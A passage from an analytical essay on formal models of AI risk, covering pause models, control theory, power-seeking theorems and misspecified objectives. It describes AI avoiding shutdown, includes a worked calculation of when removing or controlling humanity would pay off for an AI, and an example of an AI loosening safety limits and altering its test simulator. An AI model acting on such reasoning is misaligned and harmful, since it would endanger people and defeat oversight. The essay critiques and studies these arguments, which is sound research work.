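Here x is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows, and δ̄, α and β are positive constants. A poor society allows all of it, and the hazard rises with technology. A richer society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it gives up more and more for safety. If the curvature of utility, γ, is above 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely; otherwise, catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the hazard's rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern that economists describe for pollution.

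In the numerical example, γ is 1.5. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, keeps rising for about 25 years and then declines, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A sudden jump ten years ahead along the technology path would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

By the same figures, the argument is only a weak one against a short pause. A one-year pause would add 0.001 to X, which is about 0.43, and lower the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If people used the year to learn something that cut all later hazard by 0.25 percent, the pause would, on balance, raise the chance of survival. The model leaves out that possibility because its only source of safety is a richer planner's willingness to pay for it.

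The theorem also depends on the whole path of technology speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample, also with pure state hazard, in which the hazard is the product of technology, which grows as (1 + t)^k, and a safety factor, which shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology grows. With k = 0.5, X is 2 and humanity survives with a probability of about 14 percent. Accelerating technology to k = 1.5 makes X infinite, so the probability falls to zero. People who want to pause or speed up AI rarely mean to do the same to vaccines, law and government, so the counterexample is at least as close to their proposals as the theorem is.

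Trammell and Aschenbrenner then turn to step hazard, which they call transition risk, and let it vary with Ȧ^ζ. If policy does not respond, the effect of acceleration changes sign at ζ = 1. (Jones's models have ζ = 1 built in, so the speed of progress before the planner stops makes no difference to the total risk.) An optimal planner moves the threshold to

ζ = 1 + β/(γ − 1)

which is 5 in an example with β = 2 and γ = 1.5. Take ζ = 2. Doubling the speed for a moment then doubles the risk per unit of new technology if policy stays the same, but cuts it by about a third if the planner responds optimally and has already begun to give up consumption for safety. The planner reacts to the greater danger by giving up more consumption, and a single sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time.

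That assumption is generous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. Some safety measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, cover any number of biological experiments, but others, such as safety equipment, have to be bought for each laboratory. They write that the transition model offers only "two limited lessons", namely that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on transition risk and that policy can change when acceleration helps. They add that their results assume optimal policy, and cite work arguing that actual policy is far from optimal. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", though a positive rate can still be lower than the present one.

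### Two ways to slow down when research achieves nothing

Gan works out the case in which safety research produces no knowledge at all, with the hazards rescaled so that a laboratory at full speed still has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Whether delay is pointless in this case depends on the kind of delay, although the hazard accounting seems to imply that any delay would be.

One rule limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, instead of the usual 50, until the laboratory reaches the final level. This raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule stops capability research for the first 12 months and then lets the laboratory return to its usual share. This lowers the probability by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything during those months.

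Computing power explains the difference. It quadruples during the pause, so the laboratory resumes research at twice the speed it would have had a year earlier, and it stays ahead of the full-speed pace at every later level. Gan writes the time t_p at which it reaches a given level after the pause in terms of the full-speed time t_0:

2^(t_p/12) = 2^(t_0/12) + 1

The final level arrives after 23.2 months, only 5.2 months late. The laboratory spends twelve extra months with its weakest and safest model, then moves quickly through the dangerous ones. Under the permanent limit, the laboratory moves more slowly at every level, including the most dangerous. The number of months spent in the upper half of the capability range follows from Gan's equations.

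| Rule | Final level reached | Time in the upper half of the range | Change in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | month 18 | 2.9 months | none |
| Limit on capability research | month 30 | 3.8 months | +5.4 points |
| Twelve-month pause at the start | month 23.2 | 2.1 months | −4.7 points |

The pause itself adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster passage afterwards reduces it by 0.201. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because by then the model that the laboratory keeps running is too dangerous. If computing power did not grow during an early pause, the pause would not reduce the later hazard, and the risk would rise by 0.7 points. Of the rules Gan considers, requiring the laboratory to do its research with models 21 months old raises the risk most, by 16.8 points, because it slows research most at the end.

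All these figures assume that step hazard is proportional to speed. Gan notes that without this assumption, a rapid catch-up could add to the danger, a worry known in AI policy as overhang. The next table repeats the calculation with other exponents, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent and the full-speed hazard the same at every level.

| Step hazard proportional to | Limit on capability research | Twelve-month pause at the start |
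|---|---|---|
| Speed | +5.4 points | −4.7 points |
| Speed squared | +1.6 points | +2.7 points |
| Speed cubed | −1.6 points | +10.2 points |

Using the cube reverses both of Gan's conclusions, though nothing else in the scenario changes. No figure in the calibration supports one row over another.

If research does work, the equation for safety knowledge also affects the best time to pause. In Gan's basic version, knowledge keeps its full value as models get stronger, and the best time to start a twelve-month pause devoted largely to safety research is the very beginning. Gan then lets half the knowledge become useless over the takeoff and makes research on the strongest models three times as productive, which moves the best start to month 9.2. Timing matters less here, though, since waiting until then cuts the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at once.

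### An optimal controller with no margin for error

Control engineers learned in the 1970s that optimality in a model can be worth very little outside it. The small example from the discussion of Kalman's work shows the good case. There dx/dt = x + u, and the rule u = −kx is optimal for a cost on distance and effort only if k is at least 2. Suppose now that the control acts with m times the strength the engineer assumed. Then

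dx/dt = (1 − mk) x

and x still returns to zero as long as m is greater than 1/k. A rule with k of 2 or more therefore survives any loss of strength up to half and any increase at all. Engineers call this tolerance a gain margin. Controllers that are optimal for linear equations and a quadratic cost always have it, provided that they can measure the whole state.

Controllers usually can't measure every quantity they need. Engineers therefore estimate the missing quantities from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with the model's own prediction, and the controller acts on the estimate as if it were exact. This combination, called LQG control, is provably optimal if the equations are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). For some years nobody knew whether it also guaranteed a stability margin. *Guaranteed margins for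 LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) gave a counterexample showing that it does not.

His system has two state variables, and the controller can measure only x1:

dx1/dt = x1 + x2 + w

dx2/dt = x2 + m u + w

measurement = x1 + v

Here w and v are random noise. The controller is optimal for m = 1, with a cost at each moment of q(x1 + x2)² + u². It reacts to its estimate of the state with strength f = 2 + √(4 + q), and it corrects that estimate from new measurements with strength d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the intensity of the noise w. Doyle shows that the system can be stable only if

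m < 1 + 1/(d f)

With q and σ both equal to 1, the product d f is about 18, and the system becomes unstable if the control is 5.6 percent stronger than the engineer assumed. With both equal to 10,000, an error of one part in ten thousand is enough. No choice of q and σ gives a margin above 6.25 percent. The system fails because the controller never measures x2. It infers x2 from the model, including the assumed effect of its own past actions, and when that assumption is slightly wrong, it reacts forcefully to a state the system is not in.

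The proof of optimality is correct, but the objective accounts only for noise within the equations, not for the chance that an equation is wrong. Assuming more noise or penalizing control effort less were reputed to produce more robust designs, but in Doyle's example both shrink the margin. He concludes that engineers have to check each design separately, not that every LQG controller is fragile. An author who derives the best pace for AI from an equation with a proportional step hazard has the same problem, since the theorem doesn't show how the plan performs if the exponent is 1.2 rather than 1.

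### Guarantees against a bounded set of errors

Engineers developed robust control largely in response to such problems. They specify a set of possible errors in the model and look for one controller that works for all of them. In the one-variable example, suppose tests show that the true strength m lies between 0.5 and 2. Any k above 2 then returns x to zero for every m in this range. The rule with k = 1.5, which works if the model is exactly right, fails when m is near 0.5. If m might be zero, no rule works, because the control might have no effect on x.

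Gan's two promises have this structure, with the productivity of safety research in place of m. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo use a worst-case standard for a regulator who controls how fast a technology spreads while people find out whether it is harmful. A speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best guarantee across different ways of learning. Their framework can also include safety work by letting a harmful technology become harmless at a rate that does not rise as the technology spreads. The best limit then depends on that rate, so someone has to supply a value for it.

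A robust guarantee holds only for the set of errors it covers. An engineer can measure a motor a hundred times and use the results to bound its strength. For AI risk, the set has to include errors in the form of the equations, such as the exponent on speed, and nobody has measurements that would bound those. Widening the set makes the resulting rule more cautious, until eventually no rule can provide the guarantee.

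Perrier is the most explicit advocate of bringing these methods to AI. He complains that alignment research lacks proofs and that researchers work on separate parts of the problem without knowing how their controls affect one another. He proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from chips and data centers through training and behavior to government, each with its own state, measurements and controls. A formal model of each layer would let engineers work out, for example, whether a change in training undermines a filter on the outputs.

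His worked example joins two layers. The state is the list of a model's internal weights, w, and the control is the update u that the training process applies:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

where y is a safety score and c a known list of coefficients. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the score, and a feedback rule acts on the estimate. Perrier points out that the pair is jointly optimal. It is also an LQG controller, the class for which Doyle showed that optimality guarantees no margin. That does not make this particular controller fragile, but someone would have to test it against errors in c and in the straight-line relation between weights and behavior, which is surely wrong for a large neural network.

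Perrier considers the objection that AI systems are too large and too nonlinear for control theory. He replies that stochastic and robust control exist to handle uncertainty, and that approximate models can still yield useful bounds. Others object that an AI can exploit loopholes in formal objectives, and he answers that every method that optimizes something has this problem. He sees experiments as a complement to formal theory, and thinks the theory can guide them.

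The reply about complexity is incomplete, because an approximate model yields a bound on behavior only if the approximation error is also bounded. Perrier himself writes that a guarantee about outputs must cover both their randomness and the remaining error in what engineers know about the system. His list of future research includes models of AI agents that are simple enough to analyze but still faithful, with state variables for what the system's internal activity means. It also includes models of how agents interact with human overseers and with each other, to cover deception and collusion. These models are still missing, whereas an engineer designing an autopilot has their equivalents before starting.

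### What licenses the step from model to world

Economists have argued for longer about the step from model to world, and their closest parallel to AI risk is climate policy. Integrated assessment models combine an economy with a climate to calculate how much damage an extra ton of carbon dioxide does. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Robert Pindyck answered "very little". Modelers choose inputs such as the discount rate more or less freely, and the results depend heavily on them. In his view, the function that converts warming into lost output has no basis in theory or data, particularly at high temperatures. The models also provide no information about the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which he considers the main reason to worry. He concluded that they give a misleading impression of precision, and that it would be better to work openly from rough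 judgments about how likely and how bad a catastrophe might be.

A hazard function plays the same role in an AI model that a damage function plays in a climate model. Climate economists can observe what a hot year does to a harvest, but nobody has observed a loss of control over a system more capable than people, so h(F) and k(F) are extrapolations from the start. Pindyck's alternative does not avoid this problem, because rough judgments still have to be combined somehow, and an equation at least shows how the author combined them.

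The finance economist Paul Pfleiderer was more concerned with how people use a model after publication. In *Chameleons* (2014), he described models whose conclusions people apply to the world even though the assumptions have a doubtful connection to it. When a critic attacks the assumptions, defenders say that the model is only a theoretical exercise, and when the critic has gone, they use it for policy advice again. Pfleiderer recommended checking the assumptions against ordinary knowledge before applying the conclusion. He argued that a model needs this check even though all models simplify, and even when its assumptions are hard to test. He also warned that a theorist can usually find assumptions that produce a desired result. The theorems on rationalizing behavior make this suspicion precise for objectives.

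2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's statement that faster growth raises transition risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. It then asserts that slower progress becomes safer only "under extremely narrow conditions", and on that basis advises companies that risk "is not eliminated by waiting". But the quoted condition is not narrow, since every exponent above 1 meets it. 2PM correctly reports that zero growth is never the safest course in the model as long as there is some state hazard, but it does not follow that slowing down from today's speed would be more dangerous. 2PM also omits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own caveats that the result is no argument against regulating risky technologies and that policy may be far from optimal.

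A more hopeful answer is that a result deserves belief if many different models produce it. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that every model of a population distorts something, so one should look for conclusions that hold across models with different distortions. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni apply the idea to economics in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They separate a model's substantive assumptions, which describe the mechanism, from those that only make the mathematics manageable. If a result still holds when economists replace the second kind with other assumptions, it probably comes from the mechanism. Showing that the mechanism operates in the world still takes evidence. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models means little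 unless there is reason to think that one of them is close to the truth.

Gan runs a check of this kind, with ten versions of how safety research works. They differ in how productive the research is, whether it improves with stronger models or more computing power, how much knowledge fades, and whether danger continues after the takeoff. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers lowers the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 points, and an early pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The effect of a ceiling on monthly hazard ranges from a 24-point increase in risk to a 74-point decrease. The case for early safety research is therefore fairly robust to doubts about how that research works, as long as it produces some knowledge. But none of the versions changes the proportional step hazard, so they are not independent in Levins's sense on that point, and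 their agreement is no evidence about it.

Many theorists would reply that this criticism misses the purpose of simple models. In 1978 the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian compared such models to caricatures, which exaggerate one feature of a situation so that people can see what it does. On this view, the models shouldn't be used to estimate quantities, and Gan's zero-productivity case succeeds whatever the true exponent is. It shows that a pause can shorten the time spent with dangerous systems, which is far from obvious, and why a permanent limit lengthens it.

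This is a good defense of the models, but it narrows what they can support. A mechanism shows that an effect can happen, but advice requires knowing that the effect outweighs those working against it, which again depends on quantities. For example, moving quickly past dangerous levels reduces state hazard but may increase step hazard, and a simplified model of either effect alone doesn't show whether total hazard rises or falls.

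Simple models can still identify which quantities to compare. If a laboratory pauses and afterwards repeats the path it would have followed, Gan shows that a short pause lowers the cumulative hazard, per month of waiting, by about

m R − w

where R is the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. In the calibrated scenario this is 0.117 at the start of the takeoff and turns negative at month 15.9. The dates depend on the calibration, but the comparison itself underlies Binder's and Bostrom's launch models as well, and anyone who proposes a pause ought to have a view on all three quantities.

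### Tests for a given model

A reader without the time to rebuild a model can still put some pressure on it.

1. Change an exponent and refit. Where the author has made one quantity proportional to another, try the square or the square root, adjust the constants until the model again matches the figures it started from, and see whether the advice changes direction. Gan's zero-productivity results fail this test, while the minimum learning time passes it for the exponent on speed, because its derivation uses only the final model's state hazard.
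2. Remove assumptions one at a time to find the one that produces the result. The benefit of a pause without learning disappears as soon as computing power stops growing, so a reader who expects a treaty to freeze the supply of chips should ignore it.
3. Compare the action in the model with the one under debate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem is about speeding up all technology, and their result on stagnation is about stopping for ever. A proposal to hold back one kind of AI system for a year is neither.
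4. Ask what evidence could separate the chosen equation from a rival that fits the same numbers. A single estimate of total risk cannot reveal the exponent on speed. Records of serious incidents from periods of fast and slow development might, if the incidents resemble the catastrophe closely enough.
5. If the author claims a guarantee, find the set of errors it covers and who put the limits on that set. Then look for the most plausible error outside it, and work out how large that error must be before the recommended action does more harm than the alternative.

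## What an advanced AI would find optimal

The planners in the launch models represent humanity. Some researchers use the same mathematics with the AI as the decision-maker, to predict how a very capable system would treat people.

Two arguments about what an advanced AI would find optimal reach opposite conclusions. According to a set of theorems, the best policy for most objectives is to keep options open and gain power, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. Isachenkov argues that a superintelligence would do best in the long run by preserving an independent humanity. Both arguments depend on the same four premises, and the table shows the assumptions each argument requires.

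| Premise | Power-seeking theorems | Isachenkov's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The system maximizes a fixed objective | A reward for each state | Its own long-term payoff |
| The objective has the stated form | Any rewards, with every rearrangement of them counting equally | The payoff depends heavily on what only independent humans supply |
| The dynamics are right | Staying on leads to more possible futures than shutdown does | Humans stay useful for ever, and no substitute appears |
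| The system finds the optimum | Yes, in the original results | Yes, over an endless horizon |

### Why most reward functions favor staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the step-by-step counterpart of a control problem. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. As γ approaches 1, the agent's choices come to depend only on its long-run average reward, and so on the states it ends up in.

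Suppose an agent can either turn itself off forever or stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. The three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so shutting down is optimal in those two and staying on is optimal in the other four. If the agent could instead settle in any of 99 states by staying on, that choice would be optimal in 99 percent of the possible orders.

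The proof uses a symmetry. If being off is the best of the three, swapping the rewards of "off" and A makes staying on optimal. This matches every arrangement of rewards that favors shutdown with one that favors staying on, and no two are matched with the same one, so shutdown can't be optimal in more than half of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues extend this to any two actions where swapping pairs of states turns everything the agent can do after one action into something it can do after the other. The action with the larger set of possibilities then tends to be optimal, provided that the agent has no other way into either set.

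"Most reward functions" is defined here by counting the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of these rearrangements favor it as favor the alternative. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each rearrangement has one ballot. The result is not the probability that a real system will have such rewards, and they note that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others.

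They define the power of a state s as the average, over a range of reward functions R, of how well an agent could do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

V is the value function from dynamic programming. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent random draws between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, and a state with 99 such places has a power of 0.99.

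A choice that gives an agent more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's environments, one route leads to three possible final states, and a shorter route leads to two of those three. The longer route has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but with random rewards it is optimal only a third of the time, because the best final state is usually one that the agent can reach by the shorter route.

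The theorems cover some much larger environments, such as the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of long-run patterns of movement. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favor survival, although very few resemble the game's actual score.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later dropped the premise that the system finds the optimum. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that a change in its inputs, such as the reward function, can redirect its choice from one outcome to another. Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. In the small example, even an agent that always picked the worst final state would turn itself off in only two of the six arrangements. Dropping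 the premise makes the result more general, but it also shows that the tendency to seek power comes from how many arrangements favor it and has little to do with intelligence.

Turner and colleagues qualified their results by noting that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents in most real tasks cannot observe the whole state, and that designers try to specify good rewards instead of arbitrary ones. They only conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and said they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. The theorems cover shutdown and the range of available options, so the claim of danger to humanity depends on the conjecture.

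### What a count of reward functions can predict

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people often conflate three claims: that power would help an agent achieve most goals, that intelligent agents will therefore tend to pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

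A defender of the theorems can reply that an optimal policy accounts for everything the agent values. If an AI's reward function included enough concern for people, its best policy would leave them in charge. The disagreement is then about how likely such a reward function is, and Thorstad's more damaging objection concerns that likelihood.

He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Suppose that Dreamland has 98 states in the small example, and that the agent could otherwise settle in A or B. The best final state is then in Dreamland in 98 percent of the arrangements, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there voluntarily. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. But a sensible agent might regard all the sheep-counting states as much the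 same. In that case, the rewards of different states are not interchangeable, and counting rearrangements is no longer a good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown either.

I think the second answer is clearly better. It makes the number of states an assumption that can decide the result, much like the exponent on speed in the hazard models. A modeler who describes shutdown as one state and the rest of the world as thousands has largely determined the result before proving anything. That description has some basis, because a running system can bring about more different futures than one that is off. But the theorem also requires the agent's objective to distinguish among those futures in a way that makes rearranged rewards a reasonable guide to its actual rewards.

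Thorstad adds that an agent maximizes its own rewards, not rearrangements of them. An agent that assigns a reward of 3 to being off and 2 or less to everything else will shut down, whatever other arrangements of those rewards would favor. The other arrangements matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead, which depends on how training works.

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that agents' desires are random, and asks what rational agents would then tend to do. He finds that they would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. These biases can be small. Suppose an agent chooses between two certain outcomes and an even lottery over two others, and the strength of its desire for each outcome is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. The lottery is the best choice 29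 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent without any bias.

Gallow also finds some tendency to preserve options but, as Thorstad reports, doubts that it favors disempowering humans. Without humans, an agent would have fewer others to interact with, which could close off options. Isachenkov's argument centers on a similar idea.

### Guided Symbiosis

Isachenkov's Theory of Guided Symbiosis is unreviewed, and he describes it in an appeal for a small research grant. He treats humanity and a future superintelligence as a single dynamic system, applies the maximum principle and formulates 11 principles for their relationship. His conclusion rules out both permanent control of humanity and its elimination.

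His reasons are practical. Even a very advanced AI depends on physical infrastructure that can fail, and will face changes and risks it did not foresee. A system that eliminated or suppressed humanity would lose a source of knowledge and diversity, and some of its own ability to adapt and recover. He wants to make human survival part of the system's best strategy instead of adding it as one more constraint.

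He invites specialists in optimal control to challenge the Hamiltonian, the assumptions and the constraints, and writes that the theory may fail. He has also run tests of eight to ten hours on language models. These could show how current systems handle difficult decisions under his framework, but not what a superintelligence's payoff would be.

It does not take much mathematics to show that humans are useful to an AI. It is harder to show that they will always be useful enough, compared with what the AI would give up to keep them or to remove them. Removal is also a single large step, so checking only small changes to a peaceful path could miss it. The total payoffs of keeping and removing humanity therefore have to be compared directly.

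### A test case for removal

The following example, which is not Isachenkov's, shows when removing humanity would be optimal for an AI with the general kind of payoff that his argument requires.

Humans contribute b(t) = exp(−0.05t) a year to the AI's payoff, so their contribution starts at 1 and declines by about 5 percent a year as the AI learns to do without them. Sharing the world with them costs the AI 0.2 a year. Removing them costs it 5, once. The discount rate is 2 percent. If the AI removes humanity at time T, its payoff from these items is

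J(T) = ∫ e^(−0.02t) × (b(t) − 0.2) dt − 5 e^(−0.02T)

where the integral runs from 0 to T. The effect of waiting a little longer is

dJ/dT = e^(−0.02T) × [ b(T) − 0.2 + 0.02 × 5 ]

If the AI waits one more year, it gains the human contribution and saves a year's interest on the cost of removal, but it bears the cost of coexistence. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the human contribution, b(T), falls to the annual cost of coexistence minus the interest saved, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. This happens after ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 years. The net gain from waiting is positive before that date and negative afterwards, so the total payoff has only one peak. That payoff is −5 if the AI removes humanity at once, 4.29 if it never does and 5.71 if it does so after 46 years.

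If the contribution stayed at 1 forever, removal would never be optimal. Whether Isachenkov's conclusion holds in this model therefore depends on how fast the contribution declines, which nobody has measured. Changing other assumptions can also reverse the conclusion.

| Change to the example | When removal is optimal |
|---|---|
| None | after 46 years |
| Contribution declines by 1% a year | after 230 years |
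| Contribution never declines | never |
| Contribution declines at first but levels off at 0.15 | never |
| Discount rate of 1% | after 38 years |
| Discount rate of 4% | never |
| Removal costs 9 | after 78 years |
| Removal costs 10 | never |

In this model, a more patient AI, meaning one with a lower discount rate, removes humanity sooner. This is surprising, because an appeal to the AI's long-term interest suggests that patience should protect people. Removal is an investment, with a loss now and permanent gains afterwards, and a more patient AI accepts smaller gains in return for the same loss.

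The example so far leaves out Isachenkov's point about recovery. To include it, suppose the AI also earns 10 a year by itself, but each year faces a small chance of a breakdown that ends its payoff for good unless humans restart it. Suppose the humans always succeed and contribute nothing else. With them, the AI's future is worth (10 − 0.2)/0.02, or 490. Without them, it is worth 10/(0.02 + μ) − 5, where μ is the yearly hazard of a breakdown. The AI does better by keeping humanity if μ is above about 0.02 percent a year, or one breakdown in 5,000 years.

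That threshold is low, so the insurance argument looks quite strong. But an AI able to remove humanity might also be able to build backups that bring the hazard below the threshold. For the argument to hold, the humans would also have to be willing to restart the AI.

Suppose that the AI in the original example can take permanent control of humanity at no cost, and that control halves the human contribution but lowers the cost of coexistence from 0.2 to 0.05. Taking control becomes worthwhile once the lost contribution, b/2, falls below the 0.15 saved, which happens after 24 years. Once the AI is in control, removal is never worthwhile, because the remaining cost of 0.05 a year is less than the 0.1 of yearly interest on the cost of removal. In this version, Isachenkov is right about elimination but wrong about control.

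### Objectives that leave something out

Developers might try to avoid both dangers by giving the AI an objective that includes human welfare. Two papers from 2026 examine what happens if that objective is slightly wrong.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer has to tell an AI to make its objective safe. The designer has a true reward function. The AI knows its environment and maximizes an imperfect proxy for that function. Both functions are "consequentialist", meaning they score outcomes rather than the actions that produce them.

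The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An AI that acts without any information achieves little and does little harm, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there. An AI that skillfully maximizes a random objective may rearrange the world into something worthless to the designer. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward function:

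bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, v)

Here p measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the easiest outcome. The number v is the average true reward from maximizing a random objective, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

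D(a, b) = a log2(a/b) + (1 − a) log2((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The factor 1/p appears because any single safe outcome the designer names may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy needs a long list of alternatives.

The bound can be small or enormous, depending on p. With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, less than an ordinary digital photograph. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying an outcome takes terabytes and that the list of alternatives runs to millions or billions. The bound reaches that size only if safe outcomes are extremely rare among possible outcomes. The paper estimates neither quantity from data.

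Their theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. This assumption serves a similar purpose to equal votes in the power-seeking theorems, and it is just as open to doubt, because both people and machine-learning systems generalize from one case to another.

Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the AI generalizes perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The formula is the same, except that p now measures how attainable the groups are. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could stay just as small, since similar outcomes may be either all possible or all impossible. But if a capable AI can reliably reach even one of the groups, p is close to 1 and the bound in the numerical example falls to a few bits.

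One example of the danger is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and has to minimize recorded outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator that tests its code. A weak AI could not do this, and in the model the danger comes from competence. Another theorem shows that gently optimizing a proxy, even one with very little information, can do better than following an uninformed policy. This holds only if some of the best uninformed policies perform better than others in the actual environment, and the theorem does not identify a safe amount of optimization.

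*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a test can screen out every dangerous objective. In its model, researchers approve an AI if its values are close enough to human values, and the AI then optimizes the world with increasing power. The paper calls an AI's values catastrophic if optimizing for them with unlimited power would drive human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimization.

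One of their examples is a railway junction with two trains and four possible settings of the switches. Humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. This disagreement may matter little when optimization is weak. Suppose the AI chooses each setting with probability proportional to e^(kg), where g is the value it assigns and k is its optimizing power. The probability of a crash is 25 percent at k = 0, 31 percent at k = 1 and 70 percent at k = 10, and it approaches 100 percent as k grows.

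If people regard no state of a finite world as perfect, a single disagreement of this kind is enough, so catastrophic values can pass any test that allows an error on even one state. If people regard some states as perfect and assign at least three different values overall, the test can be looser. In a world with a million states, 10,000 of them perfect, a test that limits disagreement to 1 percent of states rules out every fully catastrophic objective, because the AI's values would have to be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one more.

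In a continuous world, by contrast, some catastrophic objective passes the test no matter how strict it is, because one can take human values and add a thin spike in value at the worst possible state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such an objective is not particularly natural.

The third model is closer to what developers might hope for. The AI cares about everything people care about but trades those things off differently. A restaurant AI that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might then serve as many meals as possible and leave everyone dissatisfied. An outcome is efficient if nothing people value can increase without a loss in something else they value. When the set of possibilities is bounded, an approved AI can push human value down to a given level if and only if at least one efficient outcome is that bad, so total catastrophe requires a set with an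 unusual shape.

All three results concern what could pass the test, not what probably would. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and note that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require assumptions about which objectives training tends to produce. Both papers suggest limiting how hard an AI optimizes. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, which choose from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the single best one.

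### Whether trained systems maximize anything

In a control problem, the system maximizes a fixed objective because the modeler specifies it that way. Developers of modern AI also specify an objective, but they use it to train a large network until it performs well, and the trained network may maximize a different objective, if any. Observing its behavior would not fully determine what it maximizes, since many reward functions can explain the same actions.

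Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective the "objective satisfaction assumption". They argue that it almost certainly fails, and split the shortfall into three parts:

total error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

The network may be unable to represent the best solution. Its training data may also differ from the world. For instance, a vision model that has seen insects mainly on leaves may fail to recognize one on another background. Finally, training may stop before it finds the best solution the network can represent. None of these three error terms can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all are zero.

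This is a good argument against treating a trained system as an exact optimizer, but it does not show how serious the shortfall is, because one misclassified insect is enough to make the assumption false. Maier and colleagues also argue that the mismatch between what developers intend and what a model does would become dangerous under strong optimization. For that to happen, the system must both make some error and pursue something consistently enough for extra capability to magnify the error.

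Turner later rejected the view of AI behind his theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk, he writes that reward in modern reinforcement learning mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. This does not imply that the network's goal is to get reward. He says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems, and he calls his two papers on the subject "irrelevant counting arguments".

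He supports this with an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Among all functions that fit a network's training data, the overwhelming majority fail on new data. If training picked one at random, a network that learned four-digit addition from examples would almost certainly fail on new sums. Real networks generalize because training strongly favors some functions over others. Counting functions therefore gives the wrong prediction, and counting an AI's possible goals may too.

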